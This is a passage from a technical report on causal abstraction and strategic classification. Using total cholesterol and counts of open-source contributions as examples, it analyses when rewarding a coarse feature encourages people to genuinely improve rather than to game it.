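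An insurer that knows about the two components can split the score. The Vitality Group's *Cholesterol Measurement Alternative* (2013), a form for members of a wellness rebate scheme, offers another test that measures how much of the total is HDL. A plan that rewarded a high share of HDL would not pay anyone for lowering HDL, since that reduces the share. The harm in the second row may exist only in the invented figures. Evidence from drug trials and genetics leaves open whether HDL has any effect of its own on the heart. If it has none, lowering it would still be gaming but would not cause that harm.

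### One rule, different people

The table alone gives a verdict on what one member does, but not on the discount itself, and the insurer needs both. Suppose a share q of the members with high levels of both kinds lower their LDL and the rest lower their HDL. Their average risk becomes .8 − .7q, which is below the original .3 only if q is greater than 5/7. If two-thirds of these members choose LDL, most of them improve but their average risk still rises.

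Different starting points can have the same result even when nobody can choose a route. Only one realisation gives a Low total, so everyone who reaches Low has a risk of .4. But the people who move there from Medium started with a risk of either .1 or .8. In the original population of Spirtes and Scheines, the average risk at Medium is about .61, so moving everyone from Medium to Low is an improvement on average, although it quadruples the risk of three people in eleven. If an insurer applied the same rule to the second population, where high HDL is more common and high LDL is rarer, the average risk would rise from .24 to .4. The definition of improvement for people with given features, I(f; x), would give opposite verdicts in the two populations when x is a Medium total, though cholesterol has the same effects in both.

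A linear model shows how far records of past behaviour can mislead. Go back to the software company that counts applicants' open-source contributions. Let A be the number of difficult contributions and B the number of easy ones, each measured relative to the average, and let the company's classifier reward their sum, S = A + B. Suppose that a difficult contribution adds two points of skill, while an easy one costs a point because it takes time from study:

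Y := 2A − B + U

where U is random noise with mean zero. In response to the classifier, every applicant makes one more contribution. A share p of them make a difficult one and the rest make an easy one, so the average change in skill is

2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1

This is the I(f) of Miller and colleagues for this classifier. It equals zero at p = 1/3. If 60 per cent of applicants choose difficult work, average skill rises by 0.8 points and the classifier incentivises improvement. If 20 per cent do, average skill falls by 0.4 points and it incentivises gaming. (If applicants add different amounts, p is the share of the added contributions that are difficult.)

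What would the company conclude from its old records, which contain only S and Y? Suppose A and B are independent and vary equally, with variance σ². The slope of a regression of skill on contributions is the covariance of the two divided by the variance of S:

(2σ² − σ²) / 2σ² = 0.5

Each contribution is associated with half a point more skill, the same slope as in the learning model of the hiring example. The company would conclude that rewarding contributions raises skill, whatever the value of p.

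The variances need not be equal. If v is the share of the variance of S that comes from A, the slope is 3v − 1, which is the formula for the true average effect with v in place of p. The regression therefore gives the right answer only if v = p, and there is no general reason for them to match. The share v describes how past applicants differed from each other, while p describes what people do to get a better score, and p can change once the company announces the rule.

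Nothing in the records need look wrong. The equation for skill can also take the form

Y = 0.5S + 1.5(A − B) + U

and if A and B are normally distributed with equal variances, A − B is independent of S. To someone who sees only S and Y, the last two terms are ordinary noise. There is no hidden common cause to find and adjust for. Dong, in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, makes this point about aggregates in general: the misleading association does not come from confounding, and only a different choice of variables removes it. *Variable Definition and Independent Components* (2022) adds that badly defined variables can also lead standard methods for discovering causes to false conclusions, and proposes a way to detect such variables by representing the data in terms of statistically independent components.

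A randomised trial of the classifier would do better than the regression. It would give 3p − 1, which would be the right figure for the applicants who took part and for any later applicants with the same p. This figure would not transfer to applicants who had less time, or who had found a list of manuals with spelling mistakes.

Dong notes that when a drug works for some people and not others, a researcher can often reduce the variation by studying people who are alike in the relevant ways. This works less well with applicants, because two of them could be alike in talent, schooling and past contributions and still choose different tasks.

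### Redescription without loss of information

In all these examples the coarse variable loses information, since the parts cannot be worked out from the total. Some of the trouble remains even when the list of features contains enough to work out the parts, for a reason that comes from Spirtes.

Spirtes asks what happens when we replace a set of variables with another set that carries the same information. For example, we can replace height and weight with their sum and difference. An action that changes only one variable in either pair changes both variables in the other. Changing height alone changes both the sum and the difference, and changing the sum alone changes both height and weight.

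The company's features behave in the same way. Each list in the next table is enough to work out A and B, and each equation is the original equation for skill rewritten in different terms, without the noise.

| Features on the list | Equation for skill | Effect of one more unit of S, with the other feature fixed |
|---|---|---|
| S and B | Y = 2S − 3B | +2 |
| S and A | Y = −S + 3A | −1 |
| S and A − B | Y = 0.5S + 1.5(A − B) | +0.5 |

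A coefficient in such an equation measures the effect of changing one variable while the others on the list stay fixed, so it depends on what the others are. An extra contribution has to be difficult if B is fixed and easy if A is fixed. If the difference between A and B is fixed, each rises by half a unit. Dong notes that holding one component fixed does not make an intervention on the sum more precise, because the intervention then becomes one on the other component.

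Spirtes thinks it would be unsurprising if some drug lowered total cholesterol and left the difference between LDL and HDL the same, so holding the difference fixed may not be an artificial case. A trial of such a drug would measure a coefficient like the one in the last row.

Whether S counts as a good or bad feature depends on the other features on the list. Raising S is improvement on the first list, but on the second it is gaming and lowers skill. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* provides algorithms that compute the best linear classifier for two features, including the case where people can genuinely improve one feature and only game the other. Before running such an algorithm on S, a company would have to say which kind of feature S is, and it could defend either answer while accepting the same facts about contributions.

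So far, redescription has changed only the verdict on a feature. The verdict on a whole classifier, I(f), stays the same as long as we describe people's responses correctly in the new terms. An applicant who makes one additional difficult contribution raises both S and A − B by one. On the third list this adds 0.5 + 1.5 = 2 points of skill, as it should.

In practice, though, researchers rarely observe responses in advance. They derive them from assumptions about cost, and simple assumptions that hold under one description of the features fail under another. Yan, Gupta and Lipton (2023), in *Discovering Optimal Scoring Mechanisms in Causal Strategic Prediction*, observe that earlier work implicitly treats features as having no effect on each other, and they generalise a common type of cost function in which each feature has its own quadratic cost. Suppose four modellers make both simplifying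 assumptions. Each assumes that changing a listed feature by *a* costs *a*²/2 and that an applicant gains one point for each unit of S.

The modeller who lists A and B predicts that applicants will add one unit of each, raising skill by one point. The other three modellers list S, and each predicts that applicants will raise S by one unit and leave the second feature unchanged. As the table shows, they predict that skill will rise by 2, fall by 1 and rise by 0.5. All four modellers have the same data and classifier, but one reports gaming and the other three report improvement.

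They disagree because the assumption of separate costs has a different meaning on each list. On the list with S and B, one more difficult contribution changes only S and costs ½, while one more easy contribution changes both features and costs 1. On the list with S and A, the costs are the other way round. A modeller who knew what the work really costs could translate this along with everything else. If the first modeller is right about the costs, for example, the correct cost function on the list with S and A is

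a_S²/2 − a_S·a_A + a_A²

where a_S and a_A are the changes in the two features. The middle term ties the two features together. With it, the model predicts a rise of two units in S and one in A, and skill rises by one point, in agreement with the first modeller. Miller and colleagues allow such terms in their own example, so their definition can accommodate the translation. A modeller who leaves the term out for simplicity has made a claim about which contributions are cheap.

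### More than one outcome

The label can be coarse too. In Spirtes and Scheines's model, HDL also causes Disease 1 and LDL also causes Disease 2. For the insurer's member with high HDL and high LDL, the expected number of diseases is the sum of her chances of the three.

| | Heart disease | Disease 1 | Disease 2 | Expected number of diseases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | .3 | .9 | .8 | 2.0 |
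| After lowering LDL | .1 | .9 | .3 | 1.3 |
| After lowering HDL | .8 | .2 | .8 | 1.8 |

Lowering HDL is gaming and harmful if the label is freedom from heart disease, but it is an improvement if the label is having fewer diseases. The large drop in Disease 1 outweighs the rise in heart disease, so the expected number of diseases falls from 2.0 to 1.8.

Counting diseases treats them as equally bad. Lowering HDL raises the chance of heart disease by .5 and reduces the chance of Disease 1 by .7, so the verdict changes back to harmful gaming if a case of heart disease is more than 1.4 times as bad as a case of Disease 1. Causal models don't include that weight, so someone has to choose it.

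The change of label also affects the insurer's original problem, because both routes from High to Medium reduce the expected number of diseases, one by 0.7 and the other by 0.2. An insurer that cared about this number could call the move an improvement without knowing how the member made it.

More detailed features would not remove this kind of flip, because "lower HDL and leave LDL alone" already describes the member's action exactly. Dong mentions a real dispute of this type, in which Hamer and colleagues in 2021 criticised a study of the genetics of homosexuality for classing as homosexual anyone who had ever had sex with someone of the same sex. Such a mixed group may produce misleading genetic associations, however well the researchers measure the genes.

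The wellness regulation defines its outcome just as broadly. A programme must be "reasonably designed to promote health or prevent disease", and the test is whether it has a reasonable chance of doing so for participants. The regulation refers to all the relevant facts and circumstances but gives no way to weigh one disease against another. Miller and colleagues note that calling an adaptation "gaming" often expresses a moral judgement, usually from the point of view of whoever operates the system. An insurer that pays mainly for heart operations might well choose heart disease as the label, while a member who fears Disease 1 would not.

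### Did only the question change?

A sceptic could reply that nothing real changes in any of these cases. The member who lowered her HDL had a .8 chance of heart disease, whatever anyone called her action. Difficult contributions add two points of skill and easy ones subtract one, whichever features are listed. On this view, the puzzles arise because someone asked a careless question about "lowering cholesterol" or "raising S" when the careful questions have clear answers.

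Much of this is right. Each realisation has a definite effect, and Spirtes and Scheines never suggest otherwise. The definition of Miller and colleagues gives one verdict for each choice of label, provided that whoever applies it records the components and can see what a person did. Careful modelling can also separate some routes that a cruder model would merge. In an example from Yan and colleagues, applicants to a doctoral programme can raise their scores on the GRE, a standard admissions test, by taking mathematics courses or by practising test questions. The courses also improve their ability to do research, while the practice may improve only the score. The model distinguishes the two because it includes coursework as a separate feature, which studying mathematics changes and which in turn raises the test score.

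But a company that sees only the number of contributions cannot ask the careful question of each applicant. It has to keep the rule or drop it, and that decision depends on the sign of 3p − 1. The answers +2 and −1 are both true, but neither is enough to decide between them. The insurer is in the same position, and so is a member who hears only that she should lower her cholesterol. Rules, advice and published lists of causal features all use coarse variables, partly because these are easier to measure, so a verdict on any of them is also in terms of coarse variables.

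Asking the question isn't always careless, either. As Dong points out, even an ideal intervention on total cholesterol is ambiguous, so a researcher could take every precaution in designing the experiment and still have no single effect to find. When the outcomes conflict, as they do for the member who lowers her HDL, even the most careful question about her action doesn't settle which label to choose.

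However, an effect that varies with the realisation doesn't always change the verdict. Suppose that easy contributions were merely less useful than difficult ones, so that Y := 2A + B + U. One more contribution would then add either two points or one, and the average gain would be 1 + p. As long as applicants only added contributions, and didn't cut back on difficult ones to make room for more easy ones, the company would know that its rule helped, though not by how much.

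## When a coarse variable has a single effect, according to causal abstraction theory

A count of contributions misleads a company badly if easy contributions lower skill, but only mildly if they raise it less than difficult ones do. Causal abstraction theory, a branch of causal modelling, gives exact conditions under which a coarse variable can replace its components. These conditions concern whether a detailed model and a coarse model of the same system give matching predictions about the effects of interventions. The papers in this field don't discuss gaming, so the applications to hiring and verdicts below are this report's additions.

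### Two routes to the same probabilities

The basic definition comes from *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, the 2017 paper by Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues that retells the cholesterol example as history. Each model in the paper has a list of allowed interventions. In one example, a room has a window and two light bulbs, and nobody can reach the switch. The allowed interventions are removing either bulb, removing both, and doing nothing.

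Two maps connect the detailed model to the coarse one. The abstraction map τ turns each detailed state into a coarse state. In the cholesterol example, τ replaces the HDL and LDL levels with their total and leaves the heart disease variable unchanged. The map ω turns each detailed intervention into a coarse one, so "set HDL high and LDL low" becomes "set total cholesterol to Medium".

Suppose we want to know what a detailed intervention i does in coarse terms. We can carry out i in the detailed model, find the probability of each detailed state, and translate the states with τ. Or we can translate the intervention with ω and carry it out in the coarse model. Rubenstein and colleagues call the coarse model an exact transformation of the detailed one if both routes lead to the same probabilities for every intervention on the list:

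τ(P_X^do(i)) = P_Y^do(ω(i))

On the left, P_X^do(i) is the distribution of detailed states after the intervention i, and τ converts it to a distribution of coarse states. On the right, P_Y^do(ω(i)) is the coarse model's distribution after the translated intervention. Every coarse intervention must also be the translation of at least one detailed intervention, so there is some way to carry it out.

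Total cholesterol fails this test. Setting HDL high and LDL low gives a Medium total and a .1 chance of heart disease, while setting HDL low and LDL high gives the same total and a .8 chance. The coarse model has only one probability of heart disease for Medium, so it can't match both.

A cleverer choice of ω would not help. After either intervention, everyone has a Medium total but only some people have heart disease. The only coarse intervention with that result is "set the total to Medium", so ω has to send both interventions there. (Doing nothing doesn't qualify, because people's totals then differ.)

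Rubenstein and colleagues suggest that ambiguous manipulations in general arise from transformations that are not exact. They also hold that a statement such as "LDL causes heart disease" is meaningful only if its model is an exact transformation of the underlying one. That seems too strict for judging gaming. Suppose skill is Y = 2A + B + U, where A counts difficult contributions and B counts easy ones. The total S = A + B then has no single effect on skill, but "making more contributions raises skill" is true of both kinds and still useful to tell an applicant.

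A transformation can also be inexact without any ambiguity of the cholesterol type. Suppose a drug sets everyone's LDL low and does not affect HDL. Some people then have a Low total and others a Medium one. No intervention on the total produces that mixture, so the detailed intervention has no translation. This matters less for judging one person's adaptation, because her HDL level is already fixed and lowering her LDL gives her one definite pair of levels.

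The detailed model may itself be a summary of a more detailed one. Rubenstein and colleagues prove that exact transformations can be chained, so an exact summary of an exact summary is also exact. They doubt that there is a "correct" model at the most detailed level. If LDL cholesterol turned out to be an exact summary of the number and content of LDL particles, a doctor could go on using it without mentioning particles.

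### Why the translation must preserve order

Rubenstein and colleagues also require ω to preserve the natural order of interventions, in which one intervention comes before another if the later one does everything the earlier one does and possibly more. For example, removing one bulb comes before removing both. They give two examples of what can happen when ω does not preserve this order. In both, an outcome depends on the sum of two components, so we can restate the examples in terms of skill and contributions.

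Suppose that applicants make one fewer easy contribution for each extra difficult one. Measured relative to the average, B is then always −A, and the sum S is always zero. If someone fixed B at zero, S would vary with A. An ω that ignored order could map "do nothing" to "set S to zero", and "set B to zero" to "do nothing". All the probabilities would match, but the coarse model would represent an intervention on S when nobody had intervened on the applicants.

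In the other example, every applicant has A = 1 and only B varies. Setting B to zero makes S equal to 1. Setting A to zero as well makes S equal to 0. The probabilities match again if ω translates these interventions as "set S to 1" and "set S to 0". But in the detailed model the second intervention adds a step to the first, whereas in the coarse model we have to undo the first to make the second. Someone who planned a series of changes with the coarse model would wrongly conclude that the steps were incompatible.

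### When an average has a single effect

The most useful result in the paper for our purposes concerns averages. Suppose there are n components, W_1 to W_n, and m outcomes, Z_1 to Z_m. One more unit of component j raises outcome i by c_ij, so that

Z_i = c_i1·W_1 + … + c_in·W_n + F_i

where F_i is noise. The coarse model keeps only the average component, W̄, and the average outcome, Z̄. The interventions on the list set all the components, all the outcomes, or both.

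Rubenstein and colleagues prove that the coarse model is exact if each component has the same total effect on the outcomes. In other words, c_1j + … + c_mj must equal the same number a for every component j. The reason is visible once we average the equations for the outcomes. Each component then appears with the coefficient a/m, and the sum of the components is n times their average:

Z̄ = (a/m)(W_1 + … + W_n) + F̄ = (an/m)·W̄ + F̄

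The paper gives the coefficient of W̄ as a/m in the theorem and the proof. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) restates the result with an/m, which is what the algebra gives. To check, suppose there is one outcome (m = 1) and two components (n = 2) that each add one point per unit (a = 1). If both components equal 1, the outcome is 2 and the average component is 1, so the coefficient must be 2, which matches an/m, whereas a/m gives 1.

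With a single outcome, the condition is that every component has the same effect per unit. This is the equal-weights case of Tsao and colleagues' proportional aggregation. The contribution count does not meet this condition when Y = 2A − B + U or when Y = 2A + B + U, and neither does total cholesterol.

The condition is easier to meet when there are several outcomes, but meeting it may be less useful. Suppose a difficult contribution adds two points to an applicant's coding skill and nothing to her writing skill, while an easy one adds two points to her writing skill and nothing to her coding skill. Each kind has a total effect of two, so the theorem applies, and one more contribution of either kind raises the average of the two skills by one point. If the label is that average, both kinds are improvement. But a company that only needs coders would choose coding skill as the label, and then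 the easy contributions are gaming.

### How a match can hide real differences

Beckers and Halpern think the definition of an exact transformation is too permissive. An abstraction is supposed to ignore only inessential differences between models, but they show that one model can be an exact transformation of another even when the two differ in clearly essential ways.

One way this can happen is through the choice of probability distribution. In their most extreme example, two unrelated models are each certain to be in one particular state, and the only allowed intervention is to do nothing. Each model is then an exact transformation of the other, even though they could disagree about everything else, because only states with nonzero probability count.

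Here is a less extreme case, which is not from the paper. Let G be 1 for applicants who are short of time to study and 0 for everyone else, and let

Y := A + B − 2GB + U

If nobody in the population is short of time, this reduces to Y = S + U, and the contribution count is an exact summary. But if an applicant is short of time (G = 1), each easy contribution lowers her skill by a point. A company could therefore verify that the count was exact for this year's applicants and still be wrong about next year's, if some of them are short of time.

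Beckers and Halpern therefore define a uniform transformation, which must work for every probability distribution over the background factors. They prove that a transformation is uniform exactly when both routes lead to the same coarse state for each setting of those factors. The contribution count fails this condition if G = 1 is possible, however rare it is.

The choice of ω, which translates interventions on one model into interventions on another, can hide differences too. Suppose a variable X_1 determines X_2 in one model, and the two are unrelated in another. The only interventions allowed in the first model set X_1, and the only ones allowed in the second set both variables to the same value. If ω translates "set X_1 to 1" as "set both to 1", and similarly for 0, each model is a uniform transformation of the other. If X_1 stands for contributions and X_2 for skill, the first model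 describes improvement and the second describes gaming, and this choice of ω hides the difference between them.

To prevent this, Beckers and Halpern let τ determine ω. An intervention leaves some detailed states possible, and τ translates these into coarse states. If the results are exactly the coarse states in which the total is Medium, the intervention translates to "set the total to Medium". If they don't correspond to any coarse intervention in this way, the intervention has no translation. Setting HDL high and LDL low translates to "set the total to Medium", as does setting HDL low and LDL high. Setting only LDL low has no translation, because the total could still be Low or Medium.

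They also require every coarse state to have at least one realisation, since otherwise the "coarse" model could contain detail that the detailed model lacks. A coarse model that meets these requirements is a τ-abstraction. The next table lists the full sequence of notions, each of which adds to the one before it.

| Notion | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Exact transformation | Both routes give the same probabilities for every intervention on the list |
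| Uniform transformation | The match holds for every distribution of the background factors |
| τ-abstraction | τ determines ω, and every coarse state has a realisation |
| Strong abstraction | Every coarse intervention is possible, and the list contains every detailed intervention that has a translation |
| Constructive abstraction | Each coarse variable summarises its own separate group of components |

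Beckers and Halpern expect constructive abstraction to be the most common notion in practice. Total cholesterol has the right form for it, with one group of two components, but the two routes don't agree, as every notion in the table requires.

Their example of a coarse model that works is a vote on a proposition. The 99 voters are split into three groups of 33, and the campaign can air either or both of two advertisements, which influence everyone within a group equally. The detailed model records each person's vote, while the coarse model records only the number of votes for the proposition in each group and which side won. If the only interventions are to air or not air the advertisements, the coarse model is a τ-abstraction. An intervention on one person's vote has no clear translation into the coarse model, because the group's total still depends on the other 32 votes. Setting all the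 votes in a group at once does translate, and adding some interventions of this sort makes the coarse model a constructive abstraction.

Each group total has a single effect in this example because every vote counts equally towards the result. Suppose instead that one group member's vote counted double in the result but only once in the group's total. (This variation is not in the paper.) A group total of one could then add either one or two to the final count, and in a close vote the winner would depend on which member had cast the group's one vote.

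The shared response to advertisements would not rule this out. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) distinguishes abstractions that group values with the same effects from abstractions that group values that earlier causes affect in the same way. Verdicts require the first kind. A company's announcement might encourage easy and difficult contributions equally, but they would still affect skill differently.

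### Grouping states by their effects

Xia and Bareinboim (2024), in *Neural Causal Abstractions*, give a condition that we can check on the detailed model before building a coarse one. They call it the abstract invariance condition. Take any two detailed states v₁ and v₂ that have the same coarse description, so that τ(v₁) = τ(v₂). For every setting u of the background factors and every coarse variable, we must have

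τ_k(f_k(v₁, u)) = τ_k(f_k(v₂, u))

Here f_k stands for the equations of the components that make up the k-th coarse variable, and τ_k is the part of τ that summarises those components. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (2025) states the condition more simply: two detailed values can't share a coarse value if they have different downstream effects.

Xia and Bareinboim imagine a study of restaurant meals and body mass index (BMI) in which a food scientist replaces three variables, carbohydrate, fat and protein, with one, calories, counting 4 per gram of carbohydrate or protein and 9 per gram of fat. Nine grams of carbohydrate and four grams of fat each contain 36 calories. For the condition to hold, swapping one for the other must not change anyone's BMI.

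They prove that some coarse model agrees with the detailed one about observations, interventions and counterfactuals (what would have happened to the same person under other interventions) if and only if the detailed model, or one equivalent to it in these respects, satisfies the condition.

A researcher may fail to find a good coarse model even when one exists. In another of their examples, patients may take two doses of a cancer drug, and the coarse variable is whether they took both. Missing one dose has the same effect as missing both, so the condition holds. But wealthier patients are more likely to take both doses, and they are the only ones the drug helps. A coarse model fitted to the records predicts that about 85 per cent of patients would recover if everyone took both doses, but the correct figure is 50 per cent. A different model with the same variables gives the right answer,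 so the error doesn't come from the choice of coarse variable.

Xia and Bareinboim give their own version of the cholesterol example, in which the chance of heart disease is .9 for people with high LDL and low HDL and .1 for everyone else. The sum of LDL and HDL violates the condition, but LDL minus HDL satisfies it because it merges only the combinations "both low" and "both high", which have the same risk.

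They note that this depends on how simple their model is. In Spirtes and Scheines's first example, people with low levels of both have a risk of .4 and people with high levels of both have a risk of .3, so the difference between the levels violates the condition too. All four combinations have different risks, so any summary that merges two or more of them violates the condition, whatever formula it uses.

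*Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt, 2016) groups detailed states by their effects. Two states belong to the same causal class if setting the system to either one gives every outcome the same probability. The classes form the coarsest description that keeps all the information about effects. If the only outcome is heart disease, Spirtes and Scheines's first example has four causal classes, one for each combination. Their second example has three, which are the Low, Medium and High totals.

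In their main illustration, a simulated population of 100 neurons responds to images. A horizontal bar in the image makes some of the neurons fire in a single pulse with probability .8, and a vertical bar makes them fire in a rhythm with probability .8. The other neurons sometimes fall into a rhythm unrelated to the image. Chalupka and colleagues generated 10,000 images and a response to each, and their algorithm grouped the images by their estimated effects. It found the right four classes (horizontal bar, vertical bar, both and neither) and ignored the irrelevant rhythm, although it was prominent in the responses.

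A company could sort contributions the same way, by running experiments and grouping those that have the same effect on skill. To do this, it would need to record what each contribution was. Chalupka and colleagues have to assume that their detailed measurements don't already merge states with different effects, and they call it an open question what happens when this assumption is false. It would be false for a company that stored only the totals, because the totals merge contributions that affect skill differently.

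They also warn that simpler causal variables are the exception. A system may have coarser variables that are good enough for one particular outcome, as the presence of a horizontal bar is for the pulse. But if the probabilities in a system were arbitrary, such variables would almost never exist. Their existence is therefore a strong sign that separate mechanisms are at work. There is no particular reason to expect that a sum chosen because it was easy to calculate will be such a variable.

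Two values of a variable belong to the same causal class if they give each outcome the same probability, whereas the abstract invariance condition requires them to have the same effect in each individual case. This difference can affect verdicts about gaming. Suppose that all applicants start with the same skill, that half learn only from difficult contributions and half only from easy ones, and that the kind they learn from adds one point of skill. Either kind then adds a point for half of the applicants, so the two kinds belong to the same causal class. But for any given applicant, one kind is improvement and the other is gaming, so the abstract invariance condition does not allow us to merge them.

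### From a single effect to a single verdict

Suppose the abstract invariance condition holds, τ leaves the label unchanged, and the classifier uses only the coarse features. Then the verdict on anyone who reaches a given coarse value doesn't depend on how that value is realised.

The proof is short. Take a person with background factors u who could reach the same coarse value through two different realisations, and let v₁ and v₂ be the states that differ only in this way. Since τ(v₁) = τ(v₂), the condition implies that the equation for the label gives the same coarse label from both. But τ doesn't change the label, so the label itself is the same. Her label before she adapted is also the same in both cases, because it doesn't depend on what she went on to do. The two routes therefore change her label by the same amount. They also change her prediction by the same amount, because the classifier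 sees the same coarse value. The verdict depends only on these two changes. (If the components affect the label by way of other variables, we can apply the condition to each of those in causal order.)

The assumption about the label is needed. In the example with two skills, the condition holds if τ replaces coding and writing with their average. The condition guarantees the same verdict for both kinds of contribution if the label is that average, but it guarantees nothing about coding.

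A verdict can be stable even if the condition fails, so the converse is false. If Y = 2A + B + U, the two kinds of contribution have different effects, so the condition fails and no exact model in terms of S exists. But both kinds are improvement, so the verdict is the same for either.

A verdict only requires the effects to agree in sign. Suppose a person's prediction rises when she reaches some coarse value. The verdict is then the same for every realisation open to her if and only if all of them raise her label or none does. Settling whether gaming is also harmful further requires that all of them lower the label or none does.

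If every realisation available to each applicant who adapts raises the label, the classifier incentivises improvement in the sense of Miller and colleagues, whatever mixture of realisations people choose. The company then doesn't need to know p, the share of contributions that are difficult, whereas it did with Y = 2A − B + U.

Agreement in sign concerns changes from a starting point, while the conditions in the literature concern the state that someone ends up in. In the simulated neuron example, Chalupka and colleagues say that setting "vertical bar" to "present" is an ambiguous manipulation (a term from Spirtes and Scheines) with respect to the pulse. The chance of a pulse afterwards is .8 if the new image also has a horizontal bar and 0 if it doesn't. But adding a vertical bar to an existing image doesn't change the chance of a pulse. If the pulse were the label and a classifier rewarded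 vertical bars, adding one would always be gaming.

### Which interventions are on the list

All of these results depend on which interventions are allowed. Rubenstein and colleagues point out that none of their examples would be exact if they allowed more interventions. In the averaging theorem, for instance, no intervention may set just one component, because the average would then still vary with the others.

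In Beckers and Halpern's physics example, the detailed model contains an object's mass, velocity and height, and the coarse model contains only its kinetic and potential energy. If we fix only the mass, every combination of energies is still possible for some velocity and height, so their rule translates this intervention as "do nothing". But changing the mass of an object with a given velocity and height does change its energies, so the two models give different results. The mismatch disappears if we allow only interventions that set mass, velocity and height together.

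Sometimes we have to exclude coarse interventions as well. Another of their examples is a grid of 100 by 100 pixels with two coarse variables, the number of black pixels in the upper half and the number in the left half. The two halves share a quarter of the grid, so the numbers can't differ by more than 2,500, and setting one can limit the values the other can take. A company that used both total contributions and easy contributions as features would face a similar restriction, because nobody can make two contributions of which five are easy.

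A shorter list of interventions can also give total cholesterol a single effect. Suppose the only way to reach a Medium total is a drug that leaves HDL high and LDL low. A coarse model can then assign a .1 chance of heart disease after the total is set to Medium, and that figure will be correct for the drug.

This model can't also be right about people whom nobody has treated. In the original population of Spirtes and Scheines, 26.8 per cent of everyone has both a Medium total and heart disease. In any model whose only variables are the total and heart disease, setting the total to Medium changes nothing for people who are already there. At least 26.8 per cent of the population would therefore have heart disease after the intervention, and the drug reduces the figure to 10 per cent. The drug does help these people, by replacing high LDL with high HDL, but the coarse model has no way to represent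 that. If "do nothing" is on the list, no exact model exists even though only one realisation is available. (If the only drug left LDL high and HDL low, an exact model would exist, because a risk of 80 per cent doesn't conflict with these figures. The model would wrongly attribute the difference between the treated and the untreated to confounding.)

A coarse model that passes the formal tests may still need checking against the actions that matter. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) examines whether a model is valid for interventions on the quantities it represents, and gives an example in which a τ-abstraction turns a valid model into an invalid one.

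Agreement in sign depends on the available actions even more, because people may be able to make the kind of change that Caetano and colleagues call incongruent. Take Y = 2A + B + U once more, and let an applicant make t fewer difficult contributions than she otherwise would and 1 + t more easy ones. Her total still goes up by one, but her skill changes by

(1 + t) − 2t = 1 − t

If t is 1, she has gamed the classifier, and if t is 2, she has also lost a point of skill.

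The same thing happens whenever two components differ in their effects. Suppose a unit of the first component adds β₁ to the label and a unit of the second adds a smaller amount, β₂. If someone trades t units of the first for 1 + t units of the second, the coarse total rises by one and the label changes by β₂ − t(β₁ − β₂), which is negative once t is large enough. Trading t units of the second for 1 + t units of the first also raises the total by one, but it changes the label by β₁ + t(β₁ − β₂), which is positive once t is large enough. If people could trade without limit, the signs would agree only when β₁ = β₂, which is the condition of the averaging theorem for a single outcome.

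For sums like these, a verdict can hold across different effects only because people are limited in what they can trade. An applicant can't withdraw work that is already public, and she has limited time to replace difficult contributions with easy ones. With Y = 2A + B + U, a company can call every increase in the total an improvement as long as each applicant gives up fewer difficult contributions than her total rises by, but it can't check this from the total.

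## What can be said when the effect is not single

A company that sees only an applicant's total can't check how she raised it, but it still has to decide whether to reward higher totals. Epidemiologists have a similar problem with body mass index (BMI). People can lower their BMI by eating less, exercising more or falling ill, and these have different effects on how long they live.

### Does obesity shorten life?

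Many observational studies have estimated that obesity greatly increases mortality. Hernán and Taubman (2008), in *Does obesity shorten life?*, argue that the causal question in these studies is unclear because they compare people with different BMIs without specifying an intervention on BMI. Different ways of changing BMI may lead to different mortality even if they produce the same BMI. They conclude that the studies violate "consistency", the condition that links what happened to people with what would have happened under an intervention. Suppose a woman with a BMI of 25 lived to 80. Consistency requires that she would also have lived to 80 if an intervention had set her BMI to 25, but whether she would have depends on the intervention.

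Pearl (2018), in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, replies that this confuses a state with the means of bringing it about. He defines the effect of obesity as that of a hypothetical minimal intervention, which sets obesity to some level and disturbs only the processes that respond to it. The side effects of diet and exercise therefore don't count as effects of obesity. Pearl compares obesity to the air pressure in a tyre. Nobody can change the pressure without changing the volume, temperature or amount of gas, yet we can still ask how pressure affects the bumpiness of the ride. He adds that, by Hernán and Taubman's standard, blood pressure would have no well-defined effect on any organ.

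He also has a practical reason to want such effects. Researchers can estimate the effect of smoking on cancer from experiments that vary cigarette advertising. People respond to advertising differently in different societies, but the effect of smoking is a stable biological fact. Once researchers know it, they can use it to assess other policies, such as tobacco taxes, in other places.

Pearl's reply deals with side effects but not with components. He accepts that BMI is only a coarse proxy for obesity, which a list of many factors would describe better, and he defends the effect of setting the whole list. This doesn't help someone who has only BMI. Losing five kilograms of fat changes BMI as much as losing five kilograms of muscle, and neither change is more minimal than the other. Tyre pressure avoids the difficulty if the ride depends only on the pressure, however volume, temperature and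 amount of gas combine to produce it. Pressure then satisfies the abstract invariance condition, unlike total cholesterol.

Pearl says that instructions that leave something open, such as "paint the wall red or blue", have a range of effects unless further assumptions narrow it to one. In the appendix to *On well-defined hypothetical interventions in the potential outcomes framework*, VanderWeele (2018) proposes that an intervention is specific enough to be well defined if each person in the population would have a unique outcome under it, or a unique probability distribution over outcomes. This test applies to one outcome at a time. In Spirtes and Scheines's second example, setting total cholesterol to Medium passes the test for heart disease but fails it for the other two illnesses.

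### Averaging over versions of a treatment

Even if there is no single effect, an analyst can report an average. VanderWeele and Hernán (2013), in *Causal Inference Under Multiple Versions of Treatment*, study causal inference without the usual assumption that a treatment has only one version. In some results, they define the effect by assigning versions according to a distribution that the analyst specifies in advance. In others, they consider a treatment made by dividing a finer variable into two categories, as "obese" divides BMI. They also describe settings in which an analyst can ignore the versions without reaching a wrong conclusion.

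Tsao and colleagues note that, for aggregates, VanderWeele and Hernán use the mix of components found among people who already have the given aggregate value. This can give a different answer from a mix chosen in advance. In the cholesterol example, equal weights gave a risk of .45 at Medium, and the population's proportions gave .61.

The mix of treatment versions in a population may also change when people no longer choose the treatment for themselves. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* (2020) illustrates this with breastfeeding. Some mothers who start breastfeeding stop before three months, and some supplement it with other food. If someone else decides that mothers will start, the duration and type of feeding may differ from those of mothers who chose to start, and the infants' weight at three months may differ as a result.

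### Cheap insurance plans

In *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, Xia and Bareinboim build the average into the coarse model itself. They call the result a projected abstraction. Setting a coarse variable to the value v now means drawing one of its realisations, c, with probability

P(c | τ(c) = v, pa)

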